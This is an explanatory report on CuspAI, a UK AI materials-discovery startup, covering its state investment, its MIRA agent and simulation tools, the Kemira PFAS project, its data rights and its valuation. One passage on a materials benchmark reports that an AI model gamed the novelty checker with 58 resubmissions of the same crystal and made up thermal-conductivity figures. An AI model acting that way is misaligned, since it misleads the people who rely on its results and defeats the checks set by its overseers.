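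Any state venture fund faces a trade-off, because the companies that private investors have already vetted and want to invest in are the safest for taxpayers but need public money least. A new fund has good reason to include some of them, since a run of early failures could end its political support. But if most of its investments were like this one, the fund's purpose would be unclear.

Members of Parliament have asked how anyone will know whether the fund works. In its answer on value for money, the government said it would judge the fund by how well it grows important AI companies and keeps them in Britain, attracts private capital and strengthens the wider industry, alongside the usual controls on public spending. The amount of private capital the fund attracts is difficult to measure. If officials credited a £10m investment with all the other money in CuspAI's round, the fund would appear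 to have attracted £32 for every pound it spent, though nearly all of that money would have come anyway. A parliamentary committee's follow-up points for the science department include how it will measure private investment linked to public spending on AI, and what "sovereign AI capability" means.

Some venture capitalists also feared at the launch that the fund would be slow and bureaucratic, but it announced its first four equity investments little over three months later. In the debate on the fund, a questioner asked for a promise that it would not support companies that train models on copyrighted work without a licence, wherever the training takes place. The fund's published terms require companies to comply with applicable laws, including British copyright law, but leave open what they may do overseas. This probably matters less for CuspAI than for a company that generates text or music.

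Keeping CuspAI in Britain is a harder problem. Sovereign AI does not require its companies to stay, and Travers Smith think it is probably right to use "incentives, not mandates", because compulsion rarely produces the best companies. In *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, the government says every startup it supports has a "meaningful presence" in the country. It counts a company as anchored if its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large proportion of its staff are in Britain. By that definition, CuspAI could move its headquarters to California and still qualify if enough of its people stayed in Cambridge.

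### Could the government block a sale?

The British government can intervene in a company's takeover without owning shares in it. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of a company that does certain kinds of work in any of 17 sensitive sectors. These include advanced materials and AI, although Southgate notes in *Investing in AI companies* that the duty covers only some kinds of AI development. Ministers can block a deal or attach conditions to protect national security, and can also examine smaller purchases that give a buyer material influence.

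Neither Sovereign AI nor Invest-NL mentioned a notification or review when they announced their investments in CuspAI. The Series B investors together bought only about 15% to 17% of the company, so no new investor could have crossed the 25% threshold. An earlier shareholder such as NEA might have crossed it by adding to its existing stake, but individual shareholdings are not public.

A takeover of the whole company would cross the threshold. If CuspAI's work fell within the legal definitions, the buyer would have to notify the government, whether or not Sovereign AI still held its shares. Ministers could then block the sale only on national security grounds. The Act gives them no general power to protect jobs in Cambridge or to stop CuspAI from hiring researchers elsewhere.

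## What will the money pay for?

CuspAI plans to spend the $450m on expanding in the United States, Europe and Asia-Pacific and on building the AI Materials Foundry. The two overlap because the Foundry will have hubs in all three regions, according to IO+'s *45 companies are collaborating on an AI network for new materials* (2026). CuspAI has not published a budget.

Some of the money will go on staff. After the Series A, Edwards told Fortune (2025) that the company would hire more people and open more offices, particularly in Asia. If, for illustration, CuspAI grew to 300 people who each cost $250,000 a year, it would spend $75m a year on staff, and the round could pay them for six years without any revenue. Salaries alone are therefore unlikely to use up the money soon, which leaves plenty to spend on computing, data and laboratory work.

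MIRA, the company's software agent, involves all of these costs. The launch announcement reprinted by North American Clean Energy describes what MIRA does at each step but gives no success rates.

### From a request to a shortlist

A cement maker might want a solid to capture carbon dioxide from its chimneys. It would first have to set target properties: how much of the gas each gram should hold, how little nitrogen and water the solid should take up, how much heat it should need to release the gas, and what a kilogram may cost. This takes some expertise. Chimney gas is damp, and if the cement maker forgets to mention water, MIRA could return a solid that meets every target but falls apart in use.

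Generative models then produce candidate structures. For this job, many would probably be metal-organic frameworks, crystals in which carbon-based rods link metal atoms into a scaffold full of tiny pores. Chemists can swap the metals and the rods, so there are far more possible frameworks than anyone could make.

MIRA next predicts the properties of the proposals, which it can do for millions of them. Fast predictions usually come from neural networks trained on materials with known properties. The network predicts a property, such as how much gas a material should hold, directly from the material's structure, without calculating how the atoms move. The predictions are rough, but they only need to be good enough to rule out the worst proposals. If MIRA kept the best 1% of a million proposals, 10,000 would go on to the next step. It would also discard some good ones, especially those least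 like the training data, and these may be the materials customers would pay most for.

### Replacing quantum calculations

The remaining candidates go through a slower test, in which a computer simulates the atoms themselves. For this it needs the force on every atom. The forces depend on the electrons, which obey quantum mechanics, and chemists usually calculate them with density functional theory (DFT). DFT works out how the electrons spread around a given arrangement of atoms, and from that the energy of the arrangement. It is slow, and it gets much slower as the number of atoms, n, grows:

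DFT: time ∝ n³

learned model: time ∝ n

Doubling the number of atoms makes DFT eight times slower but a learned model only twice as slow.

The learned model that CuspAI plans to use in the Foundry is Meta's Universal Model for Atoms, or UMA. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025), in *UMA*, trained it on about half a billion arrangements of atoms for which DFT had already supplied the energies and forces. Given the elements and positions of the atoms in a new arrangement, UMA estimates the energy, E, in less than a second, where DFT can take hours. The force on each atom follows from how the energy changes when that atom moves:

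F = −∂E/∂r

Here r is the atom's position. If moving the atom slightly left lowers the energy, the force pulls it left. The simulation moves every atom a tiny step based on its speed and the force on it, gets new forces from UMA, and repeats.

A million such steps typically cover about a billionth of a second of the material's behavior. If each step needed an hour of DFT, the simulation would take 114 years. Wood and colleagues report that a small version of UMA can simulate 1,000 atoms at 24 steps a second on one Nvidia H100 chip, so a million steps would take less than 12 hours.

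A model that covers most of chemistry has to be large, and large models are normally slow. UMA gets around this by storing several sets of weights, W₁, W₂ and so on, and blending them in proportions α₁, α₂ and so on that suit the material:

W* = α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + …

The proportions depend on properties such as the elements present and the total electric charge. These stay the same while the atoms move, so the computer can do the blending once, before the simulation starts, and then run a much smaller network. The medium-sized version of UMA has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for any one structure.

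UMA was trained on DFT calculations, which are approximations, so it reproduces DFT's errors. It also adds its own, and these matter for the cement maker. Wood and colleagues tested how well UMA predicts the energy with which molecules stick to a material. On catalysts, its average error was 32 to 69 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), well within the 100 meV they suggest as a guide for practical use. On porous frameworks unlike those in its training data, the error was about 290 to 300 meV. At room temperature, even a 100 meV error can change the predicted uptake of a dilute gas about fiftyfold. UMA would still rank the frameworks correctly if its error were nearly the same for all of them, but a customer also needs to know how much gas the best one holds.

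This weakness is in the field where CuspAI started. UMA's training data even include the 2025 edition of OpenDAC, a carbon capture dataset that CuspAI helped Meta and Georgia Tech create.

Speed per step can also be a misleading measure of a model's practical efficiency. *UniFFBench* (2025) compared UMA and other universal models with laboratory measurements. The slowest model took about four times as long per step as the fastest, but practical efficiency differed more than 53-fold once the comparison accounted for simulations that failed to finish.

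The Foundry runs these simulations on kUPS, the open-source program by Gao, Köhler and colleagues (2026) that Nvidia's engineers helped CuspAI build. kUPS can follow atoms over time, adjust their positions until they reach a stable arrangement, and estimate how much gas a porous solid will hold. For the gas estimate, it makes random changes, such as turning, moving or adding a gas molecule, and accepts or rejects each one based on the energy and the gas pressure. The estimate is the average number of molecules in the pores over many attempts.

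CuspAI's *Packaged Simulations*, the guide to kUPS, shows that the ready-made version of this gas test treats the molecules as rigid and uses an older, simpler formula for the forces instead of UMA. CuspAI may well have a better version in-house.

Competitors can use most of the same simulation software. UMA's licence allows commercial use, with some limits on where and how it can be used, and kUPS also runs two other learned models, MACE and Orb. Nvidia is also connecting ALCHEMI, the chemistry toolkit that CuspAI is building into kUPS, to other open simulation programs. The new money can pay for more computing time than most startups could afford, but any lasting advantage will have to come from CuspAI's generative models, data and laboratory results.

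### From the computer to the laboratory

MIRA plans a synthesis route for each of the candidates that do best in simulation. The route is a recipe for making the material. For a framework, it might specify which metal salt and which carbon-based ingredient to dissolve, how hot to heat them and for how long. MIRA fits the route to the equipment available in the laboratory network, then picks a laboratory based on its capabilities, location and capacity.

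The laboratory makes the solid and checks that its atomic structure matches the design, because a recipe can easily produce a different crystal or a useless powder. It then measures how much carbon dioxide the solid takes up. MIRA records the outcome and feeds it back into the model. Failures are useful too, because chemists seldom publish them, so training only on published work gives a model few examples of what goes wrong.

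CuspAI's website lists one more stage, scaling up to "a production-ready result". Making tonnes of a material in a factory is very different from making a few grams in a laboratory, and eWeek's *CuspAI Raises $450M as AI Materials Discovery Enters Its Validation Phase* notes that CuspAI's public results are still well short of commercial use. A factory could cost more than the whole Series B, but the partner would presumably pay for it, since CuspAI wants to earn royalties rather than manufacture.

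CuspAI has not explained publicly which partner results it may reuse in the last step of the loop. It promises to keep each partner's data in a private version of the Foundry, but it also expects every validated result to add to its data advantage. It could do both if partners agree to share some results, or if the shared model learns from the results without revealing them. This matters to partners who compete with one another, because one chipmaker's failed experiments could save another months of work.

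### Who has joined the Foundry?

The published list has 49 members, although CuspAI usually says "more than 45".

| Group | Members | Examples | What they bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding partners | 31 | 3M, Hyundai, Kemira, Meta, Nvidia, Samsung | Mostly problems to solve and industrial expertise; Nvidia supplies computing and Meta develops UMA |
| Laboratory network | 15 | A*STAR, Cambridge University, Henry Royce Institute, imec | Facilities and experimental expertise |
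| Data partners | 3 | CCDC, FIZ Karlsruhe, Wiley | Crystal structures and scientific articles |

IO+ calls them all companies in its headline but "organizations" in the article. The 31 founding partners are companies, and so are Wiley and a few of the laboratories, such as the Dutch chemicals firm Avantium. Most members of the laboratory network are universities and research institutes.

About half of the 31 companies make chips or supply chipmakers. They include Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, which make machines that build up and etch away the layers of a chip. Only a few, such as the solar firms Oxford PV and Caelux, are mainly energy companies. CuspAI began with carbon capture, but this list suggests it now sees chips as its largest market, perhaps because chipmakers can pay a lot for a small amount of the right material.

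Members receive training in how to use MIRA in their own research departments, but some expect more. Toshihiko Omote, chief technology officer of Mitsui Chemicals, says on CuspAI's website that his company is committed to "internalizing cutting-edge technologies" through the work. If Mitsui's chemists learn to do the work themselves, they may need CuspAI less. Sumie Segawa of Tokyo Electron thinks the Foundry "could disrupt the current business model in the industry".

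The Henry Royce Institute will contribute "expertise, facilities and networks", while imec, a Belgian chip research centre, offers its experimental equipment and knowledge of computing. Neither laboratory says how many experiments or hours it will provide.

CuspAI has not published a joining fee or minimum order, or said who pays when MIRA sends a candidate to a laboratory. If CuspAI pays, its Foundry costs will rise with every project, and laboratory work could become one of its largest expenses. If the partner pays, CuspAI can take on more projects, but each partner will want good evidence before ordering an experiment.

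### The rights to the data

CuspAI says it has secured exclusive rights to train AI on two large databases of crystal structures. It also has licensed access to articles from Wiley and other scientific publishers, but does not claim that this access is exclusive. It has not disclosed what it pays for the databases or the articles.

A crystal structure records which atoms a solid contains and where each one sits. Chemists usually work it out by firing X-rays at a crystal and studying how they scatter. The non-profit Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC) runs the Cambridge Structural Database, which holds more than 1.4 million structures of organic and metal-organic materials, according to *Duplicate dilemma*, an article from the International Union of Crystallography. These materials include the frameworks in the cement maker's example. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German non-profit institute,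 runs the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database and sells companies and universities access to it. The database covers materials such as metals, minerals and ceramics, and FIZ Karlsruhe's *About ICSD* describes it as an almost complete list of the inorganic structures published since 1913.

These records cover materials that someone has made and measured, so a generative model trained on them should be less likely to propose materials that are too hard to make. Some chemists complained that predictions like GNoME's included such materials.

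But the positions of a solid's atoms do not show how much carbon dioxide it will hold, how long it will last or how to make it. Journal articles often report this information, which is probably why CuspAI also wanted Wiley's.

The exclusivity claim comes from CuspAI. FIZ Karlsruhe's *ICSD-Daten bilden Grundlage für neue globale KI-Initiative zur Materialforschung* (2026), the institute's statement on the deal, describes its database as one of CuspAI's central sources of experimental data but does not mention exclusivity. Nor does Suzanna Ward, who runs CCDC, in her comment on CuspAI's website. The claim may still be true, since data owners may not want to advertise an arrangement that shuts out their other customers.

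CCDC's standard rules are at least consistent with it. Under CCDC's *Licence Terms*, ordinary customers may not use its data to train or fine-tune an AI system unless CCDC expressly agrees. They may put data into an AI system temporarily for their own research, for example to ask a chatbot about a structure, provided that nobody uses the data to improve the system. The rules don't show whether CCDC could still let anyone besides CuspAI train AI on its data.

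How long CuspAI's rights last and whether they leave room for academic research are not public either. These terms matter to investors because a permanent right covering every commercial use would be very valuable, while a two-year right would mainly give CuspAI a head start. CCDC's standard terms also allow it to end a licence if the customer gets a new owner. CuspAI must have negotiated its own agreement, but if that contains a similar clause, CCDC could end access to the data if the company were sold.

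Competitors still have other sources. Anyone can download the whole Crystallography Open Database, and the Materials Project's data are also public. Neither is a full substitute for the two databases in the deal, so the deal probably makes competitors' work harder but not impossible.

Researchers do not seem to have objected publicly to CuspAI's deal, but some have complained for years about restricted access to crystal structures. The Crystallography Open Database's *Petition for Open Data in Crystallography*, which predates the deal, grew partly out of an effort to hear from crystallographers who could not obtain the Cambridge database. More than half a million authors from over 110 countries contributed the database's structures, according to RCSB PDB's *Education Corner*, and most now send them straight to CCDC, according to PSDI's *The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre*. Many did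 the work with public money, and they might reasonably ask why one company should be allowed to train on the collection when they can't.

CCDC answers the older complaint by saying that somebody has to pay for the upkeep. Its editors check and improve each entry, and CCDC's *Access Structures Terms of Use* explains that subscriptions allow both database owners to store and share structures free of charge. Money from CuspAI could help pay for the same service. This is a good argument for charging AI companies, but a weaker one for choosing only one of them, unless CuspAI paid more than several ordinary licences would have.

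### Singapore, senior hires and news since the launch

The launch announcement names one Foundry project already under way, the partnership with Singapore's A*STAR. The agency will contribute autonomous synthesis, in which robots mix, heat and test materials with little human help. This could speed up the slowest part of MIRA's loop. A computer can propose a million structures in the time a chemist takes to make one, so faster simulation helps little if candidates then wait months for a laboratory. CuspAI and A*STAR have not given a budget for the project or a date for its first results.

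Aron Walsh, the chief scientific officer, already helps to lead a separate programme between A*STAR and Imperial College London that is building an AI platform for finding catalysts. He has kept his post at Imperial, and several others from the university have joined CuspAI, including the chemist Austin Mroz and the materials researcher Lucas Garcia-Verga, according to the university. Walsh joined six months before CuspAI announced the Series B, but the new money helps to pay for his team.

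John Giannandrea will help set up the Foundry's American operations. He led AI research at Google and then ran machine learning and AI strategy at Apple. CuspAI's website lists him among its advisers, not its leadership team, which suggests he will not run the American business day to day. CuspAI has not said how many people it will employ there or whether it will build its own laboratory.

Little news of the Foundry seems to have appeared since July. *CuspAI's ‘AI Materials Foundry’ aims to fix materials discovery bottleneck* (Cozier, 2026) covered it on 10 August but reported no new members, projects or results.

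## What has CuspAI shown that its method can do?

CuspAI has shown that it can turn a customer's request into a short list of plausible designs within months. It also says it has made and tested some materials for carbon capture, but it has not published the measurements. Its best-known project, the PFAS work with Kemira, has not yet produced any public laboratory results.

### The Kemira project

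Kemira wanted a solid that removes three PFAS chemicals, GenX, PFBS and PFOS, from drinking water and industrial water. According to Kemira's *New AI-Designed Materials Show Promising Potential to Remove "Forever Chemicals"* (2026), the solid had to work at concentrations below one part per billion, survive in water, not harm the environment, and be possible to make and cheap enough to use. One part per billion is a gram of PFAS in a thousand tonnes of water. At that level, the water contains very few PFAS molecules and many others, so a filter that isn't selective enough fills up with other substances.

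CuspAI proposed metal-organic frameworks, the porous crystals it also studies for carbon capture. Its software explored about 300 trillion possible structures and delivered more than 5,000 designs, each with property data for the three chemicals. About 20 are going on to further development. Kemira says the project reached this point in six months.

Water companies mostly use granular activated carbon for this job today. Kemira already works in the market for regenerating used carbon, so it knows the product that a framework would have to outperform. It hopes for a material that is more selective and lasts longer. But its announcement does not compare any of the 20 designs with activated carbon, even in simulation.

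The search also found new functional groups, small clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule reacts. Kemira thinks they could lead to other products. The groups may be worth as much as the frameworks, because one that binds PFAS could perhaps be attached to a cheaper solid.

### How to search 300 trillion structures

A computer that tested one structure a second would need about 9.5 million years to get through 300 trillion. CuspAI did not do this, and did not even need to list them all. The number comes from multiplying the choices for each part of a framework. Suppose there are 300 patterns in which the parts can connect, 100 metal clusters to put at the corners and 100,000 carbon-based rods, and each framework uses two kinds of rod:

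300 × 100 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 300 trillion

These figures are only an illustration, since neither company has described how the search worked. But Sriram, Brabson and colleagues (2025), in *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks*, describe a generator that CuspAI was using in 2025. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and it writes a framework as a short sequence, in much the way a chatbot writes a sentence. It picks a pattern, then the metal clusters, then the rods, and each choice depends on the earlier ones:

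p(framework) = p(pattern) × p(metal | pattern) × p(rods | pattern, metal)

Another program then works out where all the atoms go. A generator that has learned which parts belong together produces few hopeless combinations. Its developers can also score a first batch, steer the next one towards the parts that did well, and repeat. Such a search may find good frameworks after examining a tiny fraction of the possible ones, though it could always miss a better one.

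So the 300 trillion is the number of structures the software could have proposed, which is a poor measure of how good the search was. Doubling the list of rods in the example would raise the total to 1.2 quadrillion without improving the search. The number of structures CuspAI simulated would be more useful, but Kemira calls it a record amount without giving a figure.

### What does "validated" mean?

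In May 2026 CuspAI and Kemira both called the 20 designs "selected priority candidates" (CuspAI, 2026). In July the Foundry announcement in North American Clean Energy described them as "twenty validated novel candidates for further testing and validation". There is no public record of a laboratory result between the two dates. Tretikov and colleagues at NEA also use the word "validated", while Coyne at Kleiner Perkins writes of "candidate designs", which is closer to Kemira's description.

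"Validation" here probably has a weak sense, that a slow, accurate simulation confirmed what a quicker method predicted, since the same sentence mentions further validation to come. But many readers will assume that somebody has tested the materials in water.

The original plan also points to computer work. When the companies announced their partnership in July 2025, Water Online (2025) reported that it would focus at first on "in silico" (computer-based) development. Kemira calls the completed part a discovery phase. It does not report that a laboratory has made any of the 20, or that any has removed PFAS from a water sample. Kemira may well have made some since May, and it would have good commercial reasons not to disclose them.

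### From candidate to product

A new material must pass through several stages before anyone can buy it, and it can fail at any of them. CuspAI's public results are all from the first three stages.

| Stage | What someone has to show | CuspAI's public results |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | Simulations give the design the right properties | About 20 candidates for Kemira |
| Made | A laboratory produces the solid and confirms its structure | Carbon capture materials from the SkyVault project, according to CuspAI |
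| Measured | Tests show that the solid does its job | The same materials, with no figures published |
| Made in bulk | A plant can produce it by the tonne at the same quality | None |
| Affordable | It does the job at a price customers will pay | None |
| Sold | Customers buy it and it lasts in use | None |

CuspAI's strongest claim is therefore about SkyVault. In its December 2025 review of the year, the company says the project's materials went from generative design "through synthesis and experimental validation in six months". That would put them two stages ahead of the Kemira candidates. But the review leaves out the materials' names, how many there were, how much carbon dioxide they held and whether they did better than existing ones. Outside chemists would need at least some of this to check the claim.

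Tretikov and colleagues also mention progress with customers "in their research of synthesised and characterized materials", which means materials that someone has made and measured. They don't say how many materials or which customers. The phrase could refer to SkyVault, confidential projects or early tests for Kemira.

The other partnerships are even harder to assess. eWeek points out that Hyundai's November 2025 announcement did not identify a finished material or give performance results. CuspAI also works on catalysts with the Danish company Topsoe and says it is expanding its semiconductor work, but no results from either have been published.

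Secrecy is normal in this business, so the gaps in the table are not evidence of failure. A chipmaker that found a better insulator would be unlikely to tell its competitors. Secrecy is a slightly weaker explanation for the gaps in carbon capture, because CuspAI has shared data openly in that field, but the company may be waiting for patents.

### CuspAI's published research

The OpenDAC dataset, described by Sriram and colleagues, is the best public evidence of the quality of CuspAI's science. Its 2025 edition contains nearly 60 million quantum calculations of how carbon dioxide, water, nitrogen and oxygen stick to about 15,000 frameworks. CuspAI's researchers designed some of the frameworks, supplied configurations with many gas molecules in the pores, and led a comparison with laboratory measurements.

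CuspAI's generator produced 53,000 frameworks for the project. The researchers relaxed each one with a quick simulation and discarded those that collapsed or broke apart at room temperature. They also rejected frameworks with overlapping atoms, badly connected metals, unsuitable pore sizes, or more than 250 atoms in the repeating unit. About 4,000 frameworks remained, and the researchers chose the 460 that added the most variety to the dataset. These 460 tended to have larger pores and lower densities than frameworks chemists had already made.

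That is a survival rate of about 8%, but the other 92% were not necessarily failures, because some of the rules, such as the limit on size, may only have kept the later calculations manageable. The 460 were meant to teach other models about unusual frameworks and are not a list of promising carbon capture materials. The paper does not report that anyone made them.

The comparison with laboratory measurements used the Henry coefficient, K, which says how much gas a solid takes up when the gas is very dilute:

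uptake = K × pressure

For carbon dioxide in well-known frameworks, the medium-sized version of UMA, Meta's simulation model, was typically off by a factor of about 1.8, compared with about 3.2 for an older formula. Laboratories measuring the same framework disagree by nearly a factor of two, so UMA's error was about as small as experiments could confirm. For nitrogen, which was not in its training data, UMA did worse than the older formula.

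Those frameworks are fairly stiff. Others bend when a molecule enters, and the models did much worse on these. The researchers tested two versions of another model, eSEN, on 59 frameworks that were free to move. One version had an R² of 0.54 and the other −1.26, where 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The second version had the smallest error in the paper's main test. Both were also poor at predicting which frameworks would deform much. A customer with a flexible framework would need slower calculations, or an experiment, before trusting the ranking.

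CuspAI's main release of 2026 so far is kUPS, its simulation program. CuspAI reports that kUPS ran a test of carbon dioxide uptake 49 times faster than RASPA, the usual program. But kUPS ran on a whole Nvidia chip, while RASPA ran on one processor core. A 32-core processor could run 32 RASPA simulations side by side, which would cut the advantage to about 1.5 times. In a second test, which used a learned model to simulate how atoms move, kUPS was 1.8 times as fast as the standard software. These gains are useful for anyone who runs many simulations, but they don't show that CuspAI's designs are better.

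### Is it ten times faster?

When CuspAI announced its Series A in September 2025, it said it could find new candidates "up to 10x faster" than traditional methods. On the same day Edwards told Fortune that the company had already gone from a customer's request to a new material that met it within six months, 20 times faster than the decade it might normally take. He thought one to two months might be possible within two years. By December CuspAI was claiming speed-ups of "several orders of magnitude", or at least a hundredfold.

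All of these could be true of different things. A neural network can replace a quantum calculation and finish thousands of times sooner. Drawing up a list of candidates involves more than calculation, so the gain there is smaller. The gain for a finished product is smaller still, because making, testing and scaling up the material take as long as before. If finding candidates takes up a share p of a project and becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

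1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

If a ten-year project spends two years finding candidates and eight on everything else, p is 0.2. Finding candidates ten times faster saves 1.8 years, which makes the whole project only 1.22 times faster. Better candidates could save more time than this if fewer of them fail in the laboratory, but CuspAI has not published a failure rate.

The Kemira project is evidence that CuspAI's method speeds up the first stage. Kemira says that work of this kind used to take years, and its account is more credible than CuspAI's because it was the customer. But Kemira does not say which earlier project it is using for comparison, how many candidates that project produced, or when the six months began. The companies announced the partnership in July 2025 and the result more than ten months later. A fair test would require a second team to work from the same brief without CuspAI's software,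 and few customers would pay for that.

### Can chemists make what it proposes?

Edwards told Fortune that CuspAI's models are "synthesis-aware" and so more likely to produce something a chemical company can make. Coyne goes further and writes that CuspAI "designs for what can be built". Testing either claim would require trying to make a batch of CuspAI's designs and counting the successes, and CuspAI has not published such a count.

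The checks that Sriram and colleagues describe are weaker. They can show that a framework makes chemical sense and holds together in a short simulation, but a chemist also needs a working recipe for making it. CuspAI may have added better checks since 2025.

Even for frameworks that chemists have already made, it is "quite common" to follow a published procedure and not get the product it describes, according to a researcher named Baumgartner in AlphaGalileo's *A community-driven standard for reporting MOF syntheses*. Good training data are also scarce. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, describes a project that collected more than 45,700 crystal structures of frameworks but only 4,161 entries linked to a synthesis. The project trained a network to suggest metal salts, rods and solvents for a given structure, and demonstrated it by making one predicted framework.

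Other researchers have gone further. *System of Agentic AI for the Discovery of Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2025) started from 349 rods that its software rated as high-confidence, and the researchers made five new frameworks. They used three approaches: combining known rods with different metals, having experts adjust rods that the AI had suggested, and making some AI designs directly. A robot tested different temperatures and proportions to find conditions that worked. This is good evidence that AI can help to produce real frameworks. But the team did not try to make all 349, so the results don't give a success rate, and the experts' adjustments make it hard to tell how much the software contributed.

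### GNoME, A-Lab and the argument over novelty

CuspAI calls its candidates for Kemira new as well as promising, but novelty is hard to establish. The best-known dispute about it began in November 2023, when *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on GNoME and, on the same day, a paper on A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. A-Lab had tried to make 58 compounds chosen by computer, and its team reported making 41 new materials in 17 days.

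Chemists challenged both papers the following year. In *Chemistry of Materials*, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed GNoME's list and found few compounds that were at once new, believable and useful. Thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. DeepMind stood by its paper and replied that other laboratories had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals. That is a good defence of the physics behind the predictions, but it doesn't show that the crystals are useful.

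The criticism of A-Lab was more damaging. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined its results in *PRX Energy* and concluded that it had made no new materials. The software had predicted crystals in which each metal occupies its own set of positions. In about two-thirds of the successes, the robots had probably made known materials in which the metals share positions at random. The two kinds of crystal can produce similar X-ray patterns, and the automatic analysis had misidentified the materials. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better.

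CuspAI could run into the same trouble if it relies on robots to confirm its designs, as it plans to do with A*STAR in Singapore. However, its rights to the Cambridge Structural Database cover the largest collection of known frameworks, so it can at least check whether someone has already reported a structure.

### How well do general AI models do?

Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* gives some idea of whether a customer needs a specialist at all. It tests whether general language models, the kind behind ordinary chatbots, can find new insulating materials for computer chips. Chipmakers would like to stack memory directly on top of processors to save energy, but the insulators between the layers trap heat. A good replacement would have to conduct heat well while still insulating electrically.

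Each model works alone, reading and writing 30 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run. A proposed material counts as a computational discovery only if it is new, stable and strong enough, conducts more than 20 watts of heat per metre per kelvin, and has a dielectric constant below 10. The dielectric constant measures how strongly a material responds to an electric field, and a low value helps signals travel quickly. The model must also write a recipe for making the material as a thin film. Another language model grades the recipe using criteria from thin-film specialists, who have checked its grading.

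These were the scores in August 2026. The company breaks down the grades of the recipes for only four of the models.

| Model | Discoveries per run, by computer | Recipes with critical flaws | Plausible recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 81% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 96% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.0 | — | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.8 | — | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 88% | 0 |
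| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | — | 0 |

All seven models found materials that passed the computer tests, more than 500 in total. Only one of these had a recipe that the grader thought a chemist would try, and Discovered Materials is now trying it. Many of the others had no reasonable way to form the right crystal, and some were dangerous.

Some models also cheated. On one early run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times. A crystal is a small block of atoms that repeats, and the model described larger and larger blocks of the same crystal, which the novelty-checking program counted as new. On another run, it made up the thermal conductivity of 15 materials in a row. A specialist that lets software agents judge their own proposals also needs to guard against this.

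Discovered Materials is a start-up that looks for new materials, so it benefits if general models seem unable to do the whole job. A poor grade shows only that the recipe looks bad to the grader, and the material may still be possible to make. The scores are for models from the summer of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Even so, the results are awkward for a company that mainly sells candidate materials. General models that anyone can rent can already propose new materials and run the simulations to check them. Specialists can still offer customers workable recipes, laboratory results and knowledge of what a factory can handle. CuspAI says it has built its system around these, but it has no score on the benchmark, so outsiders can't tell whether MIRA would write better recipes than GPT-5.6 Sol.

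## What does the $2.6bn valuation rest on?

CuspAI's valuation rests mainly on what its investors think it could earn in future. The company has not published its revenue, but by outside estimates $2.6bn would be hundreds of times its annual sales. The investors explain the price by pointing to the company's data, scientists and industrial partners, and to the size of the markets it could enter.

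### The funding history

CuspAI has announced three rounds. Journalists have also reported an extension between the last two.

| Date | Round | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Seed | $30m | Not published |
| September 2025 | Series A | $100m or slightly more | $520m |
| By April 2026 | Series A extension | Not published | Close to $800m |
| July 2026 | Series B | $450m | $2.6bn |

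CuspAI's lawyers, Mishcon de Reya, wrote that the Series A valued the company at over $500m, which supports the $520m figure from Kahn's unnamed source.

The rounds announced before 2026 add up to $130m, but the total Tech.eu gave in July implies that CuspAI had raised about $220m before the Series B. Ifeng's *Valuation soars 400%* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the June Financial Times story, gives a similar figure. About $90m therefore came from outside the rounds announced before 2026.

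A little of it may belong to the Series A. Bloomberg Law's *CuspAI in Talks to Raise $100 Million to Find New Materials* (2025) reported that the company wanted more than $100m. Quested's *CuspAI confirms $100m+ raise from global heavyweights as Hyundai joins throng* (2025) and GBx's *CuspAI’s Dr Chad Edwards on Building Two Unicorns Before Turning 35* both put a plus sign after the figure for the finished round. CuspAI would surely have announced the larger number if the round had reached $130m or $150m, so the plus sign probably covers $20m at most.

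The extension, which Sun also mentions in The Edge Singapore, probably supplied the rest. Kleinman expected it to raise tens of millions of pounds. At July's exchange rate, £60m would be about $80m, so an extension of that size and a slightly larger Series A would account for the $90m. There are no reports of a further, secret round, and the total can be explained without one.

The exact amount should be in CuspAI's filings at Companies House, the public register. British companies must report each issue of new shares there within a month, including what investors paid. None of the news stories about CuspAI's funding cites these filings.

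### How much did the share price rise?

Tech.eu calls the change from $520m to $2.6bn a five-fold jump. The valuation of the whole company rose that much, but part of the increase is the cash investors paid in, so the share price rose less.

The calculation depends on whether the two valuations include the new money, and they probably do. *Is CuspAI really worth $2.6B?* (2026), by New Market Pitch, a company that sells market research, notes that the Financial Times gave $2.6bn as the value "including the new money". Ifeng's version also gives $2.6bn as the value once the round is complete. Both describe the deal as it stood in June, but the published valuation did not change afterwards. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, describes the $520m Series A valuation as post-money in its profile *CuspAI*.

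If $2.6bn is post-money, the Series B investors bought 17.3% of the company, and the older shares were worth $2,150m. Had CuspAI issued no shares since the Series A, those older shares would be the same ones that were worth $520m in September 2025:

$2,150m ÷ $520m ≈ 4.1

But CuspAI did issue shares in between. Suppose the extension raised $90m at a post-money valuation of $800m. Its buyers then received 11.25% of the company, which left 88.75% for everyone who had held shares after the Series A:

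$2,150m × 0.8875 ÷ $520m ≈ 3.7

The share price probably rose a little under fourfold. An early employee who owned 1% of CuspAI just before the Series A had shares worth $4.2m. After the three issues of new shares, the same holding would be about 0.59% of the company and worth $15.4m. Any new share options for staff would dilute the holding further.

On the same assumptions, the price rose by about 37% between the Series A and the extension, and then by 2.7 times in the few months before the Series B. The public news from those months, mainly the Kemira result and the release of kUPS, hardly explains such a jump. The investors may have seen new contracts or data agreements in private. They may also have been competing to get into the round, which would raise the price largely regardless of how the business was doing.

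### Revenue, contracts and losses

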